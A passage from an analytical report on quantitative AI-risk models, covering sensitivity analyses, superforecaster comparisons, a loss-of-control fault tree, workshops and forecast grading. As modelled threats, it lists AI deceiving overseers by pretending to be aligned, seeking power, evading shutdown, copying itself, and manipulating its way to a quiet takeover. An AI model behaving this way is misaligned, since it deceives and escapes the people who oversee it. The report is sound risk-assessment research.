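| Damage | 65% | 7.9% (× 1.5) | 30–90% | 2.4–7.1% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 12.8% (× 2.5) | 20–90% | 2.6–11.6% |
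| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% (× 1.05) | 70–98% | 3.8–5.3% |

Disempowerment has the widest effect, followed by alignment difficulty and damage. Timelines come fourth.

Using someone else's starting figures can change which inputs matter most. In his review, Lifland gave 65% for timelines and at least 75% for every other premise. Raising timelines to 100% would therefore increase his overall estimate the most, from 30% to 46%. For people who already think that advanced AI would probably go badly, the main uncertainty is whether it will arrive before the deadline.

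The order also depends on how the modeller divides the argument. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reports that several workshop participants wanted to split the alignment premise into how likely people are to build misaligned systems and how hard aligned ones are to create. If two premises of 63% replaced the single 40% premise, each could multiply the result by at most 1.6, about the same as timelines. Merging premises gives the combined premise more influence. The MTAIR team's suggested three-step version merges the last three premises into a single takeover step of 24.7%, which could multiply the result by four.

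Changing one input at a time also assumes that the others would stay the same. The workshop participants pointed out that even if alignment is hard, some developers might succeed and use their aligned systems for defence. Someone who learned that alignment was harder than they had thought would expect fewer such defenders, and so should probably raise their estimate for disempowerment too.

### Comparing the draws

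A second method uses a simulation in which all the inputs vary at once. The analyst ranks the runs by one input, ranks them again by their results, and measures how well the two orders agree. If *d* is the difference between a run's two ranks and there are *N* runs without ties:

**Rank correlation = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*N*(*N*² − 1))**

The rank correlation is 1 if ordering the runs by input and by risk gives the same order, −1 if the two orders are opposite, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose five runs, listed from the lowest timelines input to the highest, rank second, first, third, fifth and fourth by risk. Four runs are one place out, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

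Rank correlation can miss an important input if the input's effect changes direction. In Bostrom's models, for example, the best delay is longest at intermediate rates of safety progress, so the correlation between the rate and the delay could be near zero even though the rate matters a great deal. Rank correlation can also make an input look important because it is correlated with another input that is. If AI progress is fast mainly in the runs where alignment is hard, speed will correlate with risk even if it does no harm by itself.

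Modellers of AI catastrophe do not seem to have published rank correlations, but Bates did something similar in his first essay. He compared the inputs in simulated worlds with a risk below 3% to those in worlds with a risk above 35%. The curves for incentives largely overlapped, so that input would not help much to tell a safe world from a dangerous one. Alignment difficulty was more informative, because figures of 20% or less were common in the safe worlds and almost absent from the dangerous ones.

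Bates thought two other questions were even more informative: the one about containing an AI that seeks power, and the one about whether somebody would deliberately give an AI a catastrophic task. He did test the simulated results, but he compared the curves by eye. He warned that they were very easy to misread, partly because there were many more safe worlds than dangerous ones.

### Dividing up the variance

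A third method measures how much of the spread in the results comes from each input. Logarithms make this easy for a product because they turn multiplication into addition:

**ln(risk) = ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*₆**

If the inputs are independent, their variances add up too, so each input has a definite share of the total:

**Share of input *i* = Var(ln *pᵢ*) / (Var(ln *p*₁) + … + Var(ln *p*₆))**

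The next table applies this to the same nine reviewers. The shares were calculated for this report from the published answers, and neither Carlsmith nor the MTAIR team reported them.

| Premise | All nine reviewers | Without Thorstad | Without Thorstad, each person's answers kept together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 2% | 15% | 20% |
| Incentives | 3% | 4% | 2% |
| Alignment difficulty | 56% | 22% | 25% |
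| Damage | 6% | 36% | 17% |
| Disempowerment | 32% | 21% | 25% |
| Catastrophe | 1% | 4% | 11% |

(The middle column adds up to 102% because of rounding.)

Most of the first column is due to one reviewer, the philosopher David Thorstad. He put alignment difficulty at 0.1% and disempowerment at 0.5%, and his overall risk was 0.00002%. Without him, damage has the largest share, mainly because an anonymous reviewer put it at 10%. That reviewer's overall risk was not unusually low, because their answers on timelines, alignment and disempowerment were among the highest.

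The last column takes such patterns into account. For each input, it shows the covariance between the logarithm of that input and the logarithm of the person's overall risk, divided by the variance of the logarithm of overall risk. In this column, damage falls to fourth place and timelines rise to third. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment are in the top three in every column, while incentives never exceed 4%. The order of the other inputs is unreliable because there were so few reviewers.

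Logarithms also give a lot of weight to differences between tiny risks. The step from 0.00002% to 0.2% counts four times as much as the step from 5% to 50%, although only the second would change most decisions. Dividing each input's variance by the square of its mean instead gives its share of the variance in the risk itself, ignoring the extra variance from inputs varying together. By this measure, for all nine reviewers, including Thorstad, disempowerment accounts for 31%, alignment difficulty 25%, damage 19%, timelines and incentives about 10% each, and catastrophe 3%. The order is the same as in the one-at-a-time test.

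The MTAIR team tested second-order uncertainty by spreading all six inputs by the same amount in log-odds, but the test did not rank the inputs. For small spreads, each input's contribution to the variance of the result's logarithm is proportional to (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the input's probability. With Carlsmith's figures, alignment difficulty and disempowerment would each contribute about 36% of that variance, timelines and damage 12% each, incentives 4%, and catastrophe less than 1%.

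### Swapping in someone else's numbers

The same arithmetic can show which inputs make two forecasts differ. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to estimate the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises, and he published their figures from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The last column of the table starts from his 5.1% and changes one premise at a time to the superforecasters' figure.

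| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's risk with only this figure changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 6.3% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 5.8% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 7.4% |
| Damage | 65% | 25% | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.2% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, which alone would double his result. Their answers to the last three divide it by almost fifty, so the product of all six is about 0.2%. Timelines can't explain why their estimate is lower, because they thought APS systems were more likely than he did.

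Disempowerment accounts for the largest part of the gap between the two sides, a factor of eight. The last premise, that it would be an existential catastrophe if AI systems permanently took power from people, adds a factor of 2.4. Carlsmith considers this premise largely a question of philosophy or ethics, so better forecasts of AI might not bring the two sides closer on it.

The superforecasters directly estimated the overall risk at 1%, about five times the product of their six numbers. The comparison explains the difference between the two products, but part of the superforecasters' overall view apparently did not come from these six numbers.

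### A fault tree for loss of control

A preprint posted in June 2026 estimates how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI by 2070 and tests how much several groups of inputs affect the estimate. The model combines a fault tree for the ways control could be lost with an event tree for what might follow. Engineers call this a bow-tie diagram because the two trees meet at a single event in the middle.

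The fault tree has six threats:

- AI improves itself recursively.
- AI seeks power and resources.
- AI pretends to be aligned until it can act on other goals.
- AI's values become fixed, so that people can no longer correct them.
- AI evades attempts to shut it down.
- People misuse AI as a weapon.

Two or three barriers protect against each threat, such as safety audits, off-switches and international agreements. The model multiplies a threat's starting likelihood by the chance that each of its barriers fails, and adds up the six products:

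**P(loss of control) = Σ (likelihood of threat × product of its barriers' failure probabilities)**

For example, the most likely value for deceptive AI is 20%, and its three barriers fail with probabilities of 60%, 50% and 45%. Multiplying these four numbers gives 2.7%. Adding the other five threats brings the total to 12.4%.

The modellers gave each input a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. They used a triangular distribution, in which the probability falls in a straight line from the most likely value to zero at either end. A thousand draws gave a median risk of 12.8%, and 90% of the results fell between 11.3% and 14.4%.

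They then set one group of inputs at a time to its lowest and highest values, with 10,000 draws for each test. Because the model is simple, its formula closely reproduces their results and can be used to run tests they did not report.

| Group | Inputs | Effect on the risk of losing control | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat likelihoods | 6 | 8.2–17.9% | Modellers' simulation |
| Alignment techniques | 3 | 11.5–14.1%, or about 10.5% either way in relative terms | Modellers' simulation |
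| International governance | 2 | 5–6% either way in relative terms | Modellers' simulation |
| Shutdown mechanisms | 2 | 5–6% either way in relative terms | Modellers' simulation |
| Access control | 1 | About 4% either way in relative terms | Modellers' simulation |
| Limits on computing power | 3 | About 11.5% either way in relative terms | Calculated from their inputs |
| All barriers together | 17 | 6.9–21.6% | Calculated from their inputs |

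The modellers concluded that the threats' starting likelihoods mattered most, followed by alignment techniques. However, they ranked five groups of inputs, and the groups with more inputs ranked higher. Access control came last partly because it is a single input, though it changes the result more than the three alignment inputs do on average.

The choice of groups also affects the main conclusion. Moving all 17 barriers together changes the risk more than moving all six threats together. Limits on computing power, which the modellers did not test as a group, would rank just ahead of alignment techniques. A government that used the published ranking to decide where to spend money could therefore overlook a barrier that matters at least as much in the model.

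Every barrier's range extends 10 percentage points either side of its central value, so the ranking doesn't show which barriers experts are least sure of. An analyst who thought international agreements might fail anywhere between 20% and 90% of the time would get a much wider bar for governance.

### Why the interval is so narrow

The threat test gives risks of 8.2% and 17.9%, both well outside the model's 90% interval. The interval is narrow because the main simulation draws each input independently, so high and low draws partly cancel out. If six equal, independent terms each have a relative uncertainty of 20%, their sum has a relative uncertainty of 20%/√6, or about 8%.

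The interval is narrow mostly because the model treats the six likelihoods as independent, though the modellers describe it as a sign of consistency. Their estimates for the threats come from overlapping reports and surveys, so if those sources are too pessimistic, all six likelihoods may be too high. If the six rose and fell together, the 90% interval would be roughly 9.5% to 16.5%, about twice as wide, even with the same range for each input.

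The barriers could also fail together, which would change the result much more. An AI clever enough to defeat the best barrier against deception might defeat the other two as well. The chance that all three fail would then be 45% instead of 13.5%, and the contribution from this threat would rise from 2.7% to 9%. If failures overlapped as much as the failure rates allow for every threat, the total risk would be about 38% instead of 12.4%, a far larger change than any of the published tests produces.

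The modellers warn that correlated failures could make their estimate too low, and they interpret the slightly longer upper tail of their results as a sign of such failures. But the simulation contains no correlations, so they can't be the cause of the longer tail. It comes from multiplying uncertain numbers, and from several threat ranges that extend further above the most likely value than below it.

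The structural assumption that the threats can be added up has a smaller effect on the result. It treats them as mutually exclusive, but an AI might both seek power and evade shutdown. If the six paths were independent and could overlap, the total would be 11.8% instead of 12.4%, a relative change of about 5%, similar to the effect of governance.

Many of the input ranges rest on loose inferences. For example, the modellers use a survey's median extinction risk of 5% to infer an 18% likelihood that power-seeking becomes a threat. They note that the final result resembles earlier estimates, including Carlsmith's, but this agreement is weak support because they used several of the same sources to choose the inputs.

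### The severity score

The event tree covers six consequences of losing control, from economic breakdown to human extinction. Each has its own barriers and a severity of 7 to 10 on a scale of 1 to 10. The model produces an expected severity of 1.85, which the modellers describe as the severity if control is lost. They suggest that the barriers would prevent about three-quarters of the harm.

The paper's formula multiplies the probability of losing control by the chance that each consequence's barriers fail and by its severity, then adds up the results, so the score is not conditional on losing control. With the most likely values for the barriers, the score would be 14.1 if loss of control were certain. Multiplying that by the simulated risk of losing control, about 12.8%, gives 1.8, close to the published score. The score is therefore low mainly because the model gives an 87% chance that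 people keep control.

The figure of 14.1 exceeds the top of the scale because several consequences can happen at once. If control is lost, the model implies that an average of 1.6 of the six consequences occur, with an average severity of 8.7. The worst category, which includes disempowerment and extinction, has a 23% chance of occurring.

The score's 90% interval, 1.75 to 1.96, also looks too narrow. In relative terms, it is about half as wide as the interval for loss of control. Multiplying an uncertain probability by an independent, uncertain severity can't reduce the relative spread, so the simulation may have held the probability of losing control fixed when calculating the score.

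### When timelines matter

The fault tree has no separate input for timelines. Some of its threat likelihoods partly reflect forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but the test changes all six likelihoods together, so it can't isolate the effect of timelines. One has to compare other models to see when timelines matter.

Timelines matter more when the deadline is close. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2032 and 95% by 2070, another gives 10% and 75%, and the conditional risk could be either 5% or 40%. For the risk by 2032, switching forecasters changes the result by a factor of six, and switching the conditional risk changes it by a factor of eight. For the risk by 2070, switching forecasters changes the result by a factor of less than 1.3, while switching the conditional risk still changes it by a factor of eight. If all four combinations are equally likely, timelines account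 for 43% of the log-variance for the 2032 deadline and 1% for the 2070 one.

How much a timeline input matters depends on the period the risk estimate covers. The growth parameter that can move the AI Futures Model's predicted date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049 could dominate an estimate of risk by 2035, but hardly affect an estimate of risk by 2070.

Without a deadline, the effect of timelines depends on how much the conditional risk falls as AGI arrives later. The table compares a very early arrival with a late one, using each source's own dates.

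| Source of the conditional risk | Risk with early arrival compared with late | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's five later premises, held fixed | The same for any date before 2070 | Follows from the formula |
| Lifland's 2022 forecast | 60% compared with 45%, or 1.3 times | His judgement |
| Bates's race model | About 2 times | His simulation |
| Pooled Metaculus forecasts | 50% compared with 15%, or 3.3 times | Forecasters' judgements |

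Only Bates's figure comes from changing the arrival date in a simulation. The early and late dates differ slightly between rows, but they are at least three decades apart in each of the last three rows. Conditional risk varies more steeply with arrival date in some forecasts than in others, so people can't rank timelines against other inputs until they settle how steeply it varies.

In race models like Bates's, how much the arrival date matters depends largely on the speed of safety research. In the simplified formula for such a race, if researchers solve alignment at a rate of 0.5% a year, the risk for arrival in 5 years is 1.2 times the risk for arrival in 44 years. The ratio rises to 2.2 at a rate of 2% and to seven at 5%. A one-at-a-time test would therefore make timelines look unimportant if the rate were fixed at 0.5%, but might make them look like the most important input if it were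 fixed at 5%. An analyst can find such interactions by varying the arrival date and the rate of safety progress together and reporting the result for each combination.

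## Have these models settled disagreements among forecasters?

No published model seems to have settled a disagreement about how likely an AI catastrophe is. The main models' builders don't report that any forecaster revised a risk estimate because of them, though some may have done so without announcing it. A model has clearly changed timeline forecasts at least once, when the AI Futures Project moved its own dates by years after rebuilding its model. Forecasters' existing views on risk have sometimes shaped the models instead. The forecaster who built the large Squiggle model adjusted its output towards the views of superforecasters, and Lifland chose conditional risks that matched the total he already believed.

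There is better evidence that a model can help people find out what they disagree about, and most of it comes from one workshop.

### The workshop on the MTAIR model

A member of the MTAIR team went through the 2023 model with fellows of PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety. According to that member's comment on *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, the fellows talked more about what Carlsmith's premises meant than about how likely they were.

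They agreed that "advanced capabilities", part of the definition of an APS system, was too vague. They wanted to replace it with measurable skills, such as hacking, economic manipulation or spreading propaganda, but disagreed about which skills mattered most. The order in which AI acquires abilities also affects the risk. An AI that understands its own situation before it can plan well might try to manipulate people and fail, which would be a useful warning. An AI with dangerous skills but little understanding might still do one terrible thing, such as designing and releasing a bioweapon.

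The timelines premise had a similar problem, because most available forecasts are for AGI rather than APS systems. Others are for transformative AI, which forecasters define by its effect on the world. Researchers also disagree about the order in which the three will arrive. Kokotajlo has argued that APS systems will probably come before transformative AI and perhaps before AGI, while the forecaster Matthew Barnett expects AGI first and APS systems some time later. The fellows doubted that anyone could easily adapt AGI forecasts to APS systems.

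They had even more trouble with the premise that alignment is hard. To make the later steps follow from it, they took it to mean that at least one misaligned APS system exists, and that any given APS system in use has a reasonable chance of being misaligned. But this is true in very different worlds, including some where careful companies have aligned systems and reckless competitors don't. To estimate the probability of the next premise, that there will be a trillion dollars of damage, a user has to average over all of these worlds. The table does this with invented numbers for the four kinds of world that came up in the workshop.

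| World in which alignment is hard | Share of these worlds | Chance of $1 trillion of damage | Product | Share of worlds once the damage has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned systems already defend people | 30% | 20% | 6% | 11% |
| Early accidents have led to a strong response | 30% | 40% | 12% | 22% |
| A misaligned system improves too fast for any response | 20% | 95% | 19% | 35% |
| AI advances slowly, but every system is misaligned | 20% | 90% | 18% | 33% |
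| **Total** | **100%** | | **55%** | |

The user should enter 55% for damage. For the next premise, disempowerment, the user should use the last column, because that premise assumes the damage has happened, which makes the more dangerous worlds more likely. Few people will make this adjustment in their heads. Two people could also disagree about every row and both enter 55%, and the model would then hide their disagreement.

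The damage premise suits an open attack that starts small and grows, but not a future in which people hand more and more power to a system that seems aligned and acquires its resources legally, or a quiet coup by manipulation and economic pressure. Either of those could end in a takeover without first causing a trillion dollars of damage. The fellows were also unsure whether money spent on defence counts towards the trillion. Someone who thinks a quiet coup is the most likely danger has to stretch the definition or enter a low number that makes the total risk look smaller.

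The fellows also wanted to give the outside view as much weight as the calculation, more than the model gives it by default. This was partly because the arguments, especially those about how hard alignment is, had not had much outside scrutiny, and partly because financial markets were not behaving as if transformative AI was near. That was in 2023, so the observation about markets needs rechecking.

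The organiser gave no estimates from before and after the workshop, so nobody can tell whether it changed anyone's mind about the risk. The workshop does suggest that some of the spread among Carlsmith's reviewers may come from different interpretations of his premises rather than disagreement about AI. Much of that spread comes from the premises on alignment difficulty and disempowerment, and people can estimate the probability of either while imagining quite different worlds.

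### Sceptics and worried experts compare notes

The most careful attempt to resolve the disagreement was an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023. Participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The project tested discussion and forecasting questions rather than a simulation, so its results bear on risk models only indirectly.

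*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports on an eight-week project with 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

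The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe counted only if humanity went extinct or collapsed so badly that the population stayed below a million, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than Carlsmith's, which might also include AI systems taking power permanently while billions of people lived on in reasonable comfort.

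The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but argument doesn't explain all of that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed this to the attention that AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants then looked for *cruxes*, which here meant questions whose answers, known by about 2030, would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the answer should narrow the gap by about 5%, from 22.7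 percentage points to 21.5.

A question can be informative for both people and still not bring them together. To show how informative the better questions were, Rosenberg and colleagues give two made-up examples. A concerned participant at 25% thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, the estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. A sceptic at 1% also gives some event a 20% chance, and would move to 3.37% or 0.41%. Now suppose that both are reacting to the same event. They start 24 points apart. If the event happens they end up 2.8 points apart, and if it doesn't they end up 29.3 points apart. The expected gap is:

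**20% × 2.8 + 80% × 29.3 = 24 points**

If one forecaster would remain more worried than another whatever the answer to a question, learning the answer can be expected to narrow the gap between them only if they disagree about how likely each answer is. In the institute's earlier forecasting tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about AI in the near future but disagreed about extinction, which may be why good cruxes were hard to find. The two groups also cared about different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions mostly involved alignment research, while the sceptics' involved lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power.

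### What the two groups still disagreed about

The sceptics and the concerned participants largely agreed about the arrival of advanced AI, as the project defined it. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would surpass people's cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If both groups had used these figures as the timelines input to a Carlsmith-style model, their inputs would have been almost identical.

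The concerned and sceptical groups did disagree about how long AI would take to get far beyond human ability in everything that matters, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median date they gave for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Many simulations have no input for the time between AI surpassing people at most work and AI becoming that main force.

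The gap was also much smaller when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low well-being. Because the period and the range of harms changed together, the answers don't show which change narrowed the gap more. But the sceptics were much less confident that AI would turn out well than their 0.12% estimate suggests.

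The two groups gave these answers from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants thought first of what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. This makes a model like Carlsmith's less likely to persuade sceptics, because it is such an argument with numbers attached. One commenter thought this difference in trust might come from the debate itself, since people who predict a break with history have to explain how it would happen, while their opponents can point to the past. Another replied that an argument that fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is probably not a very good one.

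Participants in projects like this fairly often fail to converge. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had joined adversarial collaborations, found that about 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of those scholars could test their theories with studies, which the participants in the AI project couldn't do.

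### The case for explicit models

The MTAIR team's main precedent for settling disagreements with a model is Rigs-to-Reefs, a California project on how to decommission the oil platforms off Santa Barbara. Oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen and government agencies had argued about this for decades. Analysts built a model of the decision, and 20 of the 22 organisations involved came to support the same plan, which the state legislature passed into law almost unanimously. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* credits the model with focusing the discussion on specific assumptions, objectives and options. The paper reports first-hand experience of the project, so its account is well informed but not neutral.

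The comparison is encouraging but inexact. Those organisations had to choose between plans for particular structures, which engineers and marine biologists could inspect. Most models of AI catastrophe don't compare plans, and their inputs concern things nobody has seen. The Californians also needed to agree only on what to do, and people might manage that for AI without agreeing on the risk. One of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

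In an essay, an assumption can pass unnoticed, but a modeler has to write it down, and a critic can then object to that assumption alone. Explicit models also expose inconsistencies, such as the fivefold gap between the superforecasters' overall estimate and the product of their answers to Carlsmith's premises. When new evidence arrives, a user can change one input and recalculate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a workshop with 22 experts, adds that building a model is useful even before anyone puts numbers in it, because it shows where evidence is missing.

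These advantages are easier to get from a small model than a large one. An inconsistency also doesn't show which number is wrong. The superforecasters could remove theirs by raising their estimates for the premises or lowering their overall estimate, and the multiplication gives no reason to prefer either.

### The case against them, and some replies

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability hides how little anyone knows. In his example, you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Going by those faces, you might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, but you know only that at least one of the six faces has a star and that as many as four could. Lohn calls the 1/6 *Belief* and the 4/6 *Plausibility*, and the gap between them comes from ignorance about the three unseen faces.

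He would therefore have experts divide their confidence into three parts: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who says 25% might assign 25% to catastrophe, 75% to no catastrophe and nothing to ignorance. A second expert could also say 25% after assigning 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%, because 0.1 is a quarter of the 0.4 points not assigned to ignorance. The second expert has hardly any evidence either way and considers a catastrophe almost entirely plausible.

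Modellers already represent doubt about a probability with second-order uncertainty, which answers part of the objection. But a second-order distribution still spreads all of its probability over definite numbers, whereas Lohn lets an expert leave most of it unassigned. The three parts in his method are guesses too, though, and a government told that the risk lies between a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7% still has to decide how much to spend on it.

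A model can list the things that must all go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, or the things that must all go right to avoid one. That choice can largely decide the result, and Bates thought that modellers neglected such choices. In the discussion of the MTAIR model, one commenter thought that an economist such as Tyler Cowen would not accept it as a real model, because it collects experts' probabilities instead of modelling how AI companies, regulators and AIs would respond to their incentives. The reply was that nobody has a mathematical model of whether China and the United States will fight over Taiwan either, and that analysts run war games and consult experts instead. That seems a fair defence of using judgement, but the model's structure is still just as important.

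Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, make the more basic objection that forecasters need a set of possible events before they can assign probabilities, and that nobody can list the catastrophes advanced AI might cause. They propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the likelihood and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. Under a federal programme, they had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

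Repeating the process would lengthen the list of imagined disasters, but it wouldn't show how many were still missing. Carpenter and colleagues accept that it can't remove the deepest uncertainty. Underwriters also know what buildings in Atlanta are worth, but they have nothing comparable for a world in which AI has taken control.

Jackson and colleagues report some agreement at their workshop on a different remedy, which is to keep several models with different structures. If the models give different totals for the risk but the same ranking of precautions, the ranking deserves more trust than any of the totals. This works only if the models don't all take their inputs from the same few surveys.

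Researchers can't check these models against past AI catastrophes, as they can check a flood model against past floods, because there haven't been any. Waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the models. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead. For example, researchers can run a trial to measure how much an AI helps novice hackers and compare the result with the model's estimate. This could work well for misuse, but it would test only the early steps of an AI takeover, because nobody can run a trial of whether humanity would regain control after losing it.

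### Grading the timeline half

Forecasters do check their predictions of AI progress against events. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their scenario *AI 2027* with events in 2025. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) concludes that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted and that most of the descriptive predictions were on track. The table gives some of the results.

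| | Predicted in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The scenario came out in April 2025 and placed the takeoff between the start and end of 2027, or 21 to 33 months later. At 65% of that pace, the takeoff would come after 32 to 51 months, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power to slow, so they moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

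Grading also involves judgement. The 65% average weights each category of prediction equally. Weighting all fifteen predictions equally gives 75%, mainly because seven of them were about computing power. The result for METR's time horizon depends on which version of the forecast one grades. Progress was at 66% of the pace in the forecasters' originally published graph, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace in a central path from their model that matched the scenario's dates.

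A scenario also describes only one path, so it is not a full forecast. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that every added detail makes a story less likely to come true. A timeline distribution includes slower and faster paths, so a year at 65% of the median pace doesn't refute the distribution. The grading also didn't settle the forecasters' own views for long, because in April they moved their dates earlier.

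Short-term results give some evidence about timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected it later. But the link is loose, since some people have long timelines because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to how close HLMI is.

Explicit models let forecasters find which input was wrong. In the LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, a reader quoted a recent assessment of Cotra's report on AI timelines. Cotra had been nearly right about how much companies would spend on computing and what it would cost, but she had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the true figure was closer to 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between a 3.7-fold and a 243-fold increase in efficiency.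 The error confirmed her critics' warning that such a complicated model might depend on one or two doubtful numbers.

This grading does not test conditional risk. Two forecasters who expected the events of *AI 2027* would get the same marks even if one put the conditional risk at 5% and the other at 60%. The closest thing to a test was a prediction that AI systems in ordinary use would cause no incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. The "MechaHitler" episode, in which xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, may have contradicted that prediction, depending on how much users provoked Grok. Even if the prediction had clearly failed, that would be weak evidence about whether a much more capable AI would try to take over. Another reader argued that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong.

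Most of the questions in the adversarial collaboration will have answers in 2030. The answers will show which group predicted the next few years better. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much to trust that group's estimate for 2100.

### Do funders, companies or governments use them?

Officials want AI developers to model risks, but there is little sign that anyone makes decisions using models that combine timelines with catastrophe risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define these methods and that experts don't agree on what they are. California's law on frontier AI requires developers to assess catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, but also leaves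 the method largely open.

Their paper deals with cyber attacks, with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and with some kinds of loss of control, and doesn't cover timeline simulations. Many of the problems it describes as unsolved apply to those simulations too:

- **Structure.** Modellers can choose between fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks and several other forms, and don't agree on which suits which risk. If two groups model the same danger in different forms, even comparing their results is difficult.
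- **Dependence.** Most models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others. A model with 5 inputs has 10 pairs that might be correlated, and one with 10 inputs has 45.
- **Change over time.** Most models describe a fixed attack on fixed defences, while real attackers and defenders keep adapting.
- **Coverage.** Nobody knows what share of the possible scenarios a model includes, so its result may be only a lower limit on the risk.
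- **Expert estimates.** Few people understand both AI and the relevant field. Language models could stand in for experts, but they would then be helping to judge the danger of systems like themselves.
- **Independence of reviewers.** Somebody has to build the models and somebody has to check them. The participants thought that one organisation should not do both, but did not settle who should do which.

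Jackson and colleagues don't name any company, funder or government that bases a decision on such a model. Open Philanthropy has probably come closest, through Carlsmith's report, its prize for Bates and the adversarial collaboration. But the prize-winning essays hardly changed the judges' views, and the organisation does not seem to have based any grant on a simulated risk.
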